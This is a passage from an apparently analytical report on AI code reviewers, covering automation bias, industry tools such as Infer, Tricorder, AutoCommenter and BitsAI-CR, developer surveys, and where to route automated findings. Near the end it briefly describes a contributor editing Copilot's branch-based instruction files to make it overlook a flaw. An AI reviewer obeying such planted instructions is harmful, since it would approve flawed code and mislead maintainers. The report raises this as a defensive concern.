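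The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so we don't know whether the extra looking helped. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked gaze. A person can look directly at a faulty line without noticing the fault, and gaze did not reliably distinguish the defects people caught from those they missed.

### Automation bias and sensible reliance

Automation bias means accepting a tool's output, or its lack of output, without checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of surveyed developers check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. Checking comments protects them against false findings, but when the AI misses a defect, there is no comment to check. One developer in Cihan and colleagues' survey worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists,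 the bot would have written it".

An AI reviewer can approve a wrong patch even when its review mentions the defect. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku on its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The model may have treated the missing behavior as something the task did not require. A maintainer who read only the verdict would miss the warning.

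Relying on a tool is often reasonable, though. Suppose a set of changes contains ten serious defects and a reviewer working alone would find five. If an AI finds four and she adds only one, the total is still five, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4's reviews. If the AI finds eight and she adds none, the review catches three more defects than she would have found alone, even though she searched less. Her reliance becomes a bias when it doesn't change with the tool's accuracy or with how serious a mistake would be.

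When less of the code is faulty, false alarms make up a larger share of an AI reviewer's rejections. For short functions, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* puts the share of mistaken rejections at about 35% if 10% of the code is defective and 12% if 30% is. A maintainer could therefore sensibly question the same tool more often in a mature project than on an agent's first drafts.

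Records of real reviews can't separate bias from learning. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The paper interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. It found no increase in approvals of human-written requests, and the typical agent request did not get smaller. But the reviewers may also have learned which agents' work they could trust, or how to give agents clearer tasks.

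To tell the difference, researchers would have to control when the AI is wrong. Gao and colleagues propose an experiment that gives reviewers both correct and flawed recommendations, with different amounts of explanation. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of automation bias in reviews of AI-written pull requests. A company could run one on its own code by randomly hiding some correct AI comments and adding some false ones, then restoring the hidden comments and retracting the false ones before the merge. If it also withheld all AI comments from a random group of reviews, it could measure whether its developers are more likely to miss a problem whose comment was hidden when they see AI comments on something else.

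## What companies and their developers report

Companies can observe developers reviewing changes to real products instead of short test programs, and some have changed a review tool for thousands of people and measured the response. But companies choose which results to publish, and the people who write about a tool usually built it.

### Infer at Facebook

Infer is a static analyzer, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. Facebook first ran it every night on all of its Android app's code, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the developers acted on almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false.

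Facebook then ran the same analysis on each change developers submitted for review, and Infer posted its findings as review comments. With this setup, developers fixed over 70% of the issues. In a separate post, Facebook put the rate at around 80%.

Developers said that a nightly report forced them to switch to a different problem, which might have nothing to do with their own work. A comment on a change they had just submitted avoided both difficulties.

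The nightly trial was small, but a rise from almost zero to 70% is far too large to be chance. Timing may not explain all of the rise. The nightly runs reported bugs anywhere in the existing code, whereas in review Infer normally reports only bugs that the change introduces. Old bugs tend to matter less, because testing and earlier reviews have already removed many serious ones. Google found signs of this when it surveyed developers about errors its checks had caught. They considered 74% of the errors caught during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those caught in existing code, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*.

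Google also found that posting warnings during review was not enough. It tried three times to get developers to use FindBugs, a static analyzer for Java. First, it put nightly results on a dashboard, but few people looked at it. Then, in 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings, but they fixed only 640 of the 3,954 they reviewed (16%). Finally, Google posted the warnings as review comments, but too many were unhelpful and developers lost confidence in them. Google dropped this integration in 2011.

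Facebook built a separate analyzer, Zoncolan, for security problems. Its findings go to the security engineer on call, who decides whether to comment on the change. Facebook tolerates more false alarms from Zoncolan because a missed security bug can do serious damage. It credits the tool with detecting 43.3% of its severe security bugs.

### Tricorder and the "Not useful" button

After FindBugs, Google built Tricorder, which runs many analyzers on each change and posts their findings in the review. Anyone can mark a finding "Not useful", a reviewer can click "Please fix", and an author can apply a suggested fix. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, used these clicks to define a rate for each analyzer:

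not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

A rate of 10% put an analyzer on probation, and its developers had to show that they were improving it. Above 25%, Google could turn the analyzer off immediately, but usually worked with its developers instead. The policy was stricter by 2018, when *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* described disabling any analyzer above 10% until its developers improved it. The Tricorder team rarely had to disable one permanently.

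The overall rate in 2014 was about 5%, but it includes only findings that somebody clicked on, so it doesn't show that developers welcomed 95% of all findings. On an average day Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 of them, and 48 got a "Not useful" click. Most of the 93,000 never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, and Google couldn't measure how many of the others anyone read.

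Sadowski and colleagues argue that a finding is in effect a false alarm whenever a developer chooses not to act on it. But their false-alarm rate leaves out every finding that developers silently ignored, as well as problems they fixed in their own editors without clicking anything.

The clicks still helped Google find problems that an accuracy test would have missed. About once a week, a developer complained that one check had miscounted the inputs to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, but the developers hadn't realized that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The complaints stopped after Google added this fact to the message.

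### AutoCommenter's filters and a randomized trial

Google's AutoCommenter was an early AI reviewer. It used a language model trained on human review comments that linked to Google's coding guidelines, and it posted similar comments when a change seemed to break a guideline. Google released it to about 3,000 volunteers in July 2022 and to all its developers in October 2023. The model was far weaker than current ones, but *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes in unusual detail how the team decided which comments to suppress.

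To protect developers' trust, the team at first suppressed every comment with a model confidence below 98%. They checked several hundred of the suppressed comments and found that around 80% were correct, so they set a separate threshold for each guideline. They also removed comments on lines that the author had not changed, which would have made up 80% of all comments. After a change in how the model generated its answers, AutoCommenter commented on 3.9% of changed files.

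Volunteers soon complained about comments based on an obsolete Python guideline, which the model had learned from old reviews. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team wrote rules to block those comments.

The share of rated comments that developers found useful then stalled at 54%. Fifteen developers from other teams rated about 370 of the same comments and found 60% useful. Some comments they rejected were correct but trivial, such as one about a missing period. The team stopped citing 22 guidelines that produced unhelpful comments and rewrote the summaries of many others, which raised the useful share to the team's target of 80%.

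In July 2023 Google turned AutoCommenter on for a random half of its developers. It found no significant change in the length of reviews, the time developers actively spent on them, or the number of exchanges between author and reviewer. Developers with AutoCommenter wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they looked up guidelines less often.

Because Google's trial of AutoCommenter used random assignment, it is better evidence on speed than the before-and-after studies of AI reviewers. Its result fits the prediction that an AI reviewer won't get changes accepted sooner. The trial is weaker evidence about current tools, because AutoCommenter commented on few files and checked only for guideline violations. Google published neither the estimated effects nor their margins of error, so we can't tell whether the trial missed a small speedup or slowdown.

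### ByteDance's second model

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built an AI reviewer that more than 12,000 of its developers used each week by early 2025. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewer produces comments. One model checks each part of a change against 219 rules. This model made many factual errors, and further training did not fix them well enough, so a second model decides whether to keep each finding. A final step groups similar comments and keeps one from each group.

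The team put precision ahead of finding every bug. Their own user studies suggested that developers who see many comments ignore all of them, and that early mistakes do lasting damage to trust. This supports the prediction that people will ignore a larger share of comments as the number of comments grows, though the paper gives no figures.

With the second model, precision reached 75%. The team also measured how often the lines a comment flagged later changed, counting only comments that developers had seen. For Go, ByteDance's main programming language, the rate was 26.7%. If precision for Go was also 75%, developers made no change after at least 64% of the correct comments. This minimum assumes that every change followed a correct comment.

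Sun, Xu and colleagues break this measure down by type of problem, which further tests the prediction that developers act more often on narrow, checkable findings. The lines later changed after about 27% of comments on defects and 21% of those on maintainability, with each type weighted by how common it was. The difference between narrow and open-ended comments was often larger. The rate was 32% for spelling errors and 41% for mistakes in converting or comparing data, but 16% for general readability and 15% for overly long functions.

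This mostly supports the prediction. The one clear exception is comments about naming conventions, which are also narrow but had a rate of only 6%. The measure counts any later change to the line, including changes the developer would have made anyway.

ByteDance removes rules whose comments are usually correct but rarely lead to a change. This removes the same kind of trivial advice that Google's raters rejected, but it could also remove important warnings. Only 11.5% of comments about SQL injection, a way to attack a database through user input, preceded a change. A company that looked only at this rate would drop the SQL injection rule and keep the spelling rule. The 11.5% figure is unreliable, since these comments made up less than 0.1% of the total.

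| Tool | Scale | Limits on comments | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer, in review | Tens of millions of lines of code | Only bugs new in the change | Issues fixed | Over 70% |
| Tricorder | 31,000 submitted versions a day | Probation for unpopular analyzers | "Not useful" share of clicks | About 5% |
| AutoCommenter | All Google developers | Confidence thresholds, changed lines only, 22 guidelines suppressed | Positive share of rated comments | 80% |
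| BitsAI-CR | Over 12,000 users a week | Second model, grouping, removal of rules | Comments whose lines later changed | 26.7% (Go) |

Developers rated only about a tenth of AutoCommenter's comments in reviews, and 80% of those ratings were positive, so roughly 8% of all its comments received a positive click. The 80% therefore doesn't show that AutoCommenter did much better than BitsAI-CR, whose figure was 26.7%.

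Infer and BitsAI-CR are easier to compare, because both figures describe what happened to the code. The kinds of problem they report explain little of the gap. Infer looks for a few kinds of serious bug, while more than half of BitsAI-CR's comments concerned maintainability, but even BitsAI-CR's comments on defects led to changes only about 27% of the time. Infer's reports may have been more convincing because they can show step by step how a program would reach the error.

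Facebook and Google both wrote about their failures, but only after finding something that worked better. A company that tried an AI reviewer and gave up has less reason to write a paper, so published results probably make success look more common than it is.

*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports criticism from the company's own experts, who judged AI reviews of ten pieces of Ericsson code. They found some reviews irrelevant or completely wrong, and others too wordy, even though the instructions set a limit of 50 words.

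### What 2,590 developers said about AI review

Some companies now let AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement. OpenAI and StrongDM have built such systems, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code. The open-source project Debian and the security organization OWASP instead require a human to review every pull request.

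Newman, Bird and colleagues wrote *Level Up!* about a company between these extremes, where people still review code but nearly everyone uses AI. They don't name this large software company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and Newman did the research as an intern there. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. They then emailed 28,130 others in July and August 2026 and analyzed 2,590 responses (9%).

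Fifty-six percent of developers said keeping up with pull requests had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. Difficulty was also no lower among developers who used AI for review more often, had seen AI comments on pull requests, or saw those comments more often.

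Overloaded reviewers have more reason to use AI review, so this doesn't mean that it is useless. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. If the agent saves him two hours, he may still find it harder to keep up than a colleague with few reviews and no agent. Also, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, so non-users were a minority.

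Seventy-eight percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Sixty-eight percent said it had made their reviews faster, and 11% said slower. Faster reviews may not shorten queues, because reviewers may also receive more pull requests. Impressions of speed can also be wrong, as the earlier survey of maintainers who used review bots suggested.

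The survey asked how often developers had various problems with AI review.

| Problem | Had it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Reviewer worried about relying on AI too much | 46% |
| Authors did not engage with AI comments | 45% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
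| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

The most common complaint about AI reviewers is that they miss things, though noise is still a problem. The 54% can only reflect misses that somebody noticed, so misses may be a bigger problem than it suggests.

Many developers filter out the noise themselves. Forty-six percent had AI generate comments and then chose which ones to post, and 39% edited the comments before posting them. Only 23% let the AI post automatically. One interviewee stopped letting his agent post automatically because colleagues complained that its comments were far too long. He now runs it privately and sorts through the results. Another avoided running AI on colleagues' pull requests because whoever runs it becomes responsible for checking what it reports.

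### The strategies developers preferred

The survey also asked which strategies helped most with the burden of review, apart from AI review itself. Each respondent could choose two.

| Strategy | Among top two |
|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 27% |
| Authors explain their intentions and decisions | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 19% |
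| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 16% |
| Authors wait until a pull request is ready before requesting review | 15% |

Most of these move work from the reviewer to the author. A separate question about AI review gave a similar result. The top choice was to run an AI review before a human looks at the code, and 69% had done this or seen others do it. Developers also valued having AI review a change several times and giving it instructions specific to the project or team.

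Newman and colleagues recommend that companies require authors to go through rounds of AI review first. Authors would deal with the false alarms themselves and might understand their code better. But some may skip this step. One engineering manager asks everyone on his team to run its review agent before opening a pull request, then repeats the review himself to check that they did. The rankings show only which strategies developers believe work. Nobody measured whether these strategies shortened queues or caught more bugs.

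The survey supports the prediction that human discussion will move to other subjects. Seventy-one percent of respondents said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI had already dealt with many small problems and because they no longer had time to read every line, a reason that would apply even if the AI reviewer were useless.

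Reviewers also seem to be teaching less. Sixty-two percent said reviews felt less like opportunities to mentor someone, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt he was only passing messages to the author's AI.

The survey didn't confirm all of the interviewees' complaints. Interviewees said authors ignored their comments or repeated the same mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common since AI-assisted coding began. The interviewees reviewed far more code than most people, and some worked on old codebases where AI performs poorly, so their experience may not be typical, as with the interviews about bot noise.

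### How the complaints compare elsewhere

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* collected complaints from a much wider range of sources. The 3,100 items were web articles and Reddit threads, not survey respondents. The researchers used a language model to label statements in them, then worked out by hand which causes and effects the writers described.

Writers disagreed about whether fully automated review improves code quality and security. Some complained that AI reviewers catch style problems but miss bugs that appear only under heavy load. Others described false alarms, such as a warning about SQL injection in a safe query. Respondents to the company survey made similar complaints, and both groups worried that automated review leaves people with fewer chances to learn from each other.

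The articles are a poor guide to how well AI reviewers work. The researchers deliberately included websites of companies that sell AI review tools, and they warn that some of the writing is advocacy and that AI may have written some of it. One article credited CodeRabbit with catching about 82% of planted bugs, with a false positive rate of 15%. Newman and colleagues' study also has a possible conflict of interest, because Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. But its main result is more believable because it does not help sell AI reviewers.

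*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, many of them found through open-source projects, mainly about reviewing AI-written pull requests. Seventy-eight percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, which agrees with the company survey. Of the 200 people who gave a substantive answer about how they had changed their own practices, only 18 mentioned using AI to help with reviews. Far more described checking code more thoroughly or asking who would take responsibility for it. The question was open-ended, so others may have used AI without mentioning it.

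In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 65% of respondents said a vague or generic AI-generated pull request description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. At Newman and colleagues' company, 47% of respondents said descriptions without the necessary context had become less common, and only 20% said more common. The two surveys seem to disagree, but both could be right, since a vague description can be a good reason to postpone a review even if it is rare. Vague descriptions may also matter more in open source, where the reviewer often doesn't know the author and can't easily ask them questions.

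Another 13% of the practitioners said they now review AI-written pull requests last. This fits the prediction that machine-written requests will wait longer, and suggests that some reviewers delay them deliberately.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to draw on the same survey. Sixty-five percent of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written request and 19% would block a human-written one.

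People may act on this distrust less than they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code changes labeled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no detectable effect. An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted slightly fewer pull requests when they were labeled as machine-written. In real projects, reviewers may be reacting less to the label than to what often comes with it, such as an author who can't explain the code.

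## Where to send each automated finding

Facebook's experience with Infer showed that even a correct finding can be wasted if it reaches the wrong person or at the wrong time. An AI reviewer such as Copilot posts comments on the pull request by default, but a project has other options.

### Seven destinations

| Destination | Whom it interrupts | Main cost | Findings that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
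| Author, before opening the request | The author, still at work on the code | Dismissing false alarms | Formatting, missing tests, likely bugs |
| Author, before human review | The author, who may have moved on | A later start to human review | Problems that only a full test run or a reading of the whole change exposes |
| Summary at the top of the request | Nobody in particular | A few seconds, and details are easy to miss | Test results, minor findings |
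| Inline comment on a line of code | The author, the reviewer and anyone following the request | Reading, checking and a notification | A specific problem, ideally with a fix |
| Blocking check | The author, and whoever can override the check | Every false alarm stops work | Failed tests, passwords in a known format |
| Specialist reviewer | A scarce expert | Expensive time | Rare, serious problems that are hard to judge |
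| Log without alerts | Nobody | Storage and an occasional audit | Types of finding that nobody has tested yet |

Interrupting a pull request's author is usually least disruptive, because the author remembers the code and can fix a mistake before anyone else reads it. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) made it easier to request a Copilot review of a draft, a pull request that its author has marked as unfinished. Projects can also choose separately whether Copilot automatically reviews drafts, newly opened requests and later changes. GitHub suggests, for example, starting with new requests and adding later changes only for critical branches (lines of development).

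Sending findings straight to the pull request's author works less well for newcomers. An experienced author may dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a newcomer might spend an hour trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Findings that go straight to newcomers should be more reliable, or come with an explanation and a fix.

To test a new type of finding, a project can log the findings for a month without showing them to anyone, then have a maintainer judge a sample before deciding whether to post them as comments.

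### When a finding is worth an interruption

A simple rule is to interrupt a person only if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the finding matters, *V* is the time saved by dealing with it now, and *C* is the time people spend reading and checking it. If a better variable name would save five minutes of confusion later and the comment takes two minutes to read, the comment is worth posting only if it is right more than 40% of the time. If five people each read it, *C* is ten minutes and the comment isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right. A security flaw that would take five working days (2,400 minutes) to clean up is worth two minutes of one person's time even if the chance that it is real is only 1 in 1,200.

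Suppose an AI reviewer posts 400 comments a month, 80 of them useful, and each comment takes two minutes to read. The project then tries a filter that keeps 100 comments, including 60 of the useful ones.

| | Comments | Useful | Reading time | Time per useful finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 400 | 80 | 800 min | 10 min |
| Kept by the filter | 100 | 60 | 200 min | 3.3 min |
| Removed by the filter | 300 | 20 | 600 min | 30 min |

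The filter cuts the time from 10 minutes to 3.3, but the decision to use it should depend on the last row. Finding the 20 lost comments would take 30 minutes each, so the filter is worthwhile if those comments would save less than 30 minutes each on average. Most comments about style or readability would not save that much.

If one of the 20 comments identifies the five-day security flaw, removing it loses four times as much time as the filter saves. The project can keep the filter but send the removed comments about security to a security engineer. If 30 of the 300 removed comments concern security, checking them would take 300 minutes even at ten minutes each, far less than the 2,400 minutes lost by missing the flaw. Everyone else would still be spared all 300 comments.

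A bad comment wastes reading time and, as ByteDance's user studies suggested, may also make people less willing to read the next one. The chance *p* is hard to know in advance. Google found with AutoCommenter that a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for records of what happened to earlier findings of the same type.

### Mediator bots

Researchers were looking for ways to reduce bot noise before AI reviewers became common. In *Bots for Pull Requests*, Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) showed 32 practitioners a three-minute animation about Ada, a maintainer whose project has so many bots that her team decides to build another to manage them. They set the story about ten years in the future so that participants would not limit themselves to what GitHub then allowed. Participants described how the new bot should behave in four situations, such as when a newcomer opens a first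 pull request or when a developer is busy with urgent work.

The researchers sorted the answers into 22 strategies. Eleven people wanted the mediator to summarize other bots' comments, and 11 wanted GitHub to move bot comments out of the human conversation. Seven suggested keeping only the latest information, for instance in one comment that the mediator updates. Five wanted the mediator to show newcomers one problem at a time. Only two suggested leaving maintainers alone until a condition is met, such as all tests passing, although this is close to what many developers now want from AI review.

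The researchers then made a prototype with a separate tab for bots and showed it to 15 of the same people. Fourteen said they would use it, and 13 preferred it to GitHub's interface. But 10 wanted the main conversation to show where a bot had commented, because the separate tab hid what the bot was responding to. Four wanted the summary moved back to the main conversation. The participants were judging a design based partly on their own suggestions, and none used it for real work.

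In *Together or Apart?* (2022), Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues built FunnelBot, a mediator that gathers other bots' messages into one comment with a collapsed section for each group. They tested it with 25 students, 19 of whom had never used a GitHub bot. The students examined copies of two pull requests from a project with four bots and had to work out what each request still needed. Thirteen saw separate bot comments first and FunnelBot second, and the other 12 saw them in reverse order.

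After the first pull request, the 12 students who used FunnelBot and the 13 who saw separate comments gave similar ratings for clarity and usefulness. Their answers showed a statistically significant difference on only one of eight questions. Three FunnelBot users said the bots gave unnecessary information, while no one in the other group did. With eight questions, one such result could easily be chance. After trying both versions, 18 of the 25 students thought FunnelBot was the faster way to find information. The researchers didn't measure speed or accuracy, so whether FunnelBot saves time is still unknown.

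A mediator like FunnelBot changes the layout of the text but not the amount. It saves time only if people can tell from the headings which sections they can safely skip. That is easier with a section headed "test coverage" than with an AI reviewer's mix of serious bugs and small suggestions.

Copilot now combines findings before anyone sees them. According to GitHub, three models review the code in the standard Balanced mode, and another merges their findings. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the more thorough Max mode uses eight review agents. A project that also uses CodeRabbit would still get a second review, possibly with many of the same findings.

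Since November, when Copilot reviews a pull request again, it has collapsed and then hidden findings unrelated to the latest changes. This resembles the practitioners' idea of keeping only the latest information, but it could hide a serious problem that is still open in one file when the author updates another. GitHub also warns that Copilot may repeat comments that developers have already resolved or voted down.

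A panel beside the code might avoid the problem of the separate tab. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes one that shows the reviewer the full AI analysis and answers questions about it. This would keep findings near the code but out of the discussion. The panel is a proposal for future tools and hasn't been tested.

### Guidelines and one-click fixes

In *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*, Wessel and colleagues turned their surveys, interviews and design sessions into seven guidelines. Bots should give short, well-organized information, display it in a suitable way, and propose something the developer can do. They should make their purpose clear and not sound too human. Projects should be able to control notifications, and the documentation should explain each setting.

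The second guideline is the most useful for routing. If people only need to know whether a check passed, the bot should set a status mark instead of posting a comment. The third guideline would make coverage reports more useful to newcomers. It is also consistent with later studies, in which developers followed AI comments more often when the comments included replacement code.

The seven guidelines are based on what people told the researchers. Nobody has compared bots that follow all seven with bots that don't, so the guidelines are more useful as a checklist than as proof that a particular design works.

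In July 2026, turning on GitHub's Code Quality product also made Copilot review every pull request. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the setting less than three weeks later.

*Suggestion Bot* (Palvannan and Brown, 2023) is an early test of the advice to offer a fix. The bot runs Black, a program that formats Python code, and posts the results as changes that the author can apply with a click. Participants first reviewed a pull request by hand, which took over seven minutes on average, and then reviewed the same code with the bot. They rated the bot's usefulness 95 out of 100.

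The paper reports that the bot made reviews faster, but it compares the seven minutes with the 50 seconds the bot took to run. People would still need time to read the bot's suggestions and check everything a formatter can't, such as whether the code works. The study was also tiny (the paper gives both five and seven as the number of participants), and every participant had seen the code before using the bot.

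Authors can format their code with Black before opening a pull request, so that nobody has to read a comment about formatting or click to accept a fix. One-click fixes make more sense where someone needs to make a judgment, such as how a program should respond to a missing value.

### Whether reviewers should see AI comments first

Reviewers who read the AI's comments first can skip problems it has already found. They may also notice a type of bug they would otherwise have forgotten to check for, as happened in Spadini and colleagues' experiment. But they may search less, which could explain why GPT-4's reviews didn't help Tufano and colleagues' participants find more planted issues.

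If the reviewer reads the code before seeing the AI's findings, the two searches for bugs are more independent. This also takes longer, since the reviewer may spend ten minutes describing a bug that the AI had already explained. The extra time seems worthwhile for a change to login code but hard to justify for a routine update, especially when the reviewer has a long queue.

Sending AI comments to the author before human review avoids much of this conflict. If the author fixes a bug the AI found, the reviewer sees neither the bug nor the comment. Comments the author disputes can stay collapsed until the reviewer has read the code once. A reviewer who knows that an AI has checked the change may still read it less carefully.

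Copilot's verdict on whether a pull request is ready to approve could have more influence than its comments. According to GitHub, the overview of every Copilot review has included this verdict since September 2026. It does not count toward the required approvals, but a maintainer who reads the overview first sees it before any code. Participants in Gao and colleagues' study usually followed such a verdict when comments accompanied it.

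A company could test whether reviewers should see AI comments and verdicts before or after forming their own first impressions by hiding them from a random half of reviewers until they have recorded those impressions. It would need to compare both defects found and time spent, because the order that finds more defects could also take longer.

### Who may approve or block

Before September 2026, Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which could not count as an approval. Administrators can now let it approve pull requests, but new commits cancel its approval, as they would a human reviewer's. GitHub's guide to Copilot reviews mentions a setting for approvals but none that lets Copilot formally request changes, which can block a merge.

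GitHub lets a project block merges with a fixed rule based on a simple calculation, such as a minimum for test coverage. By contrast, an AI reviewer's judgment can help a pull request get merged.

Approvals and rejections go wrong in different ways. Take the earlier example of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewing 1,000 Django patches, 167 of them wrong.

| Decision | Patches | Mistaken decisions | Share mistaken |
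|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 861 | 76 | 9% |
| Reject | 139 | 48 | 35% |

If all 1,000 patches merged without review, 17% of the merged patches would be wrong, so relying on the AI's approval would roughly halve that share. Its rejections would be mistaken much more often than its approvals. But an author with a correct patch will probably complain about a rejection, while a mistaken approval may go unnoticed until the software fails.

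Newer setups still miss many serious bugs. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) reports that mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% on a three-dollar budget. Approval from a reviewer that misses a third of critical bugs may be enough for a spelling correction in the documentation, but it is weak protection for a payment system.

The case for AI approval is strongest where human approval has become a formality, as it often seemed to be at the company that doubled its output. If nobody reads a routine change carefully, replacing human approval with an AI review may lose little and could catch more defects. Debian and OWASP would still require a human, partly because a person has to take responsibility for the change.

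Restricting Copilot's approvals to certain files is a reasonable start, but a file's location is only a rough guide to risk. For example, a documentation folder can contain a script that runs whenever the project publishes a release. According to GitHub, Copilot's new Adaptive setting adjusts the depth of review to each pull request's complexity and risk, but it doesn't determine who may approve the request.

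Copilot reads its project-specific instructions from the branch under review, so a contributor can change them in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. This is convenient for testing new instructions, but a dishonest contributor could try to tell Copilot to overlook something. Projects that turn approvals on should require human approval for any change to the instruction files.

When a developer asks Copilot's coding agent for a change, that developer can't provide a required approval for it, so another reviewer must. Administrators should make sure that reviewer is a person. Otherwise Copilot could both write and approve a change, and its review could miss errors because of any blind spots it shares with the coding agent.

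*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that problems with tests, security and build settings were more likely to prevent a merge than problems with documentation or style. But the subject of a finding isn't enough to justify blocking a merge automatically, because an AI's suspicion of a security flaw may be wrong, whereas anyone can reproduce a failed test.

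For serious but uncertain findings, a project can require a person to respond before the merge, such as with a fix or a short explanation of why the finding is wrong. Pull-request authors' answers can be unreliable, as Beko's labels were, so the project should require responses to only a few findings and have someone other than the author confirm each answer.

### Measuring and auditing the results

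Projects need to recheck their routing because tools, code and developers' habits change. The first step is to record outcomes by type of finding. GitHub's usage metrics API, as described in *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026), lets companies compare the number of suggestions of each type that Copilot posts with the number that developers apply. CodeRabbit reports acceptance rates by category and severity, so a company can see whether developers fix critical security problems even if they ignore minor style advice.

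The reasons developers give when resolving comments are more useful than a single acceptance rate. Developers can resolve a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", according to GitHub (2026). If they mark most comments of one type "Incorrect", the project should correct the reviewer's instructions or stop showing that type. If they mostly choose "Won't fix", the comments may be right but unimportant, and would fit better in a summary or log. A reply explaining the problem helps other people but isn't visible to Copilot.

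The vendors' figures need some checking by hand because Copilot assigns a type to each of its own suggestions and CodeRabbit determines whether a developer has fully dealt with its comment. A maintainer could check the labels on 20 or 30 comments each month.

A project should also avoid retiring a type of finding too quickly. If developers act on one of 20 comments, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 25%. A rare type that prevents one serious breach a year may also be worth keeping, even if people usually dismiss it. A project could move a weak type to the log and bring it back after an update, much as Google did with Tricorder's unpopular analyzers.

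Someone has to audit a sample of the suppressed findings, because the visible comments don't show what the filter removed. In the example above, reading a random 50 of the 300 removed comments would take 100 minutes. If none of the 50 is useful, the 300 could still include as many as 15 useful comments. The sample would have only a one-in-six chance of including the serious security flaw, so security findings need a larger sample or a full check.

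If sending findings to authors first helps reviewers, the time between the first and final human reviews should fall. GitHub's review-stage figures include the median and the 90th percentile, the time within which 90% of pull requests finish a stage. A project could try the new routing on a random half of its pull requests to separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

AI approvals need a separate audit, because nobody will report a defect in a change that no person has read. A maintainer could fully review a random one in 20 of the pull requests Copilot has approved, without seeing its comments first. If she regularly finds serious problems in one part of the code, the project should require human approval there again.
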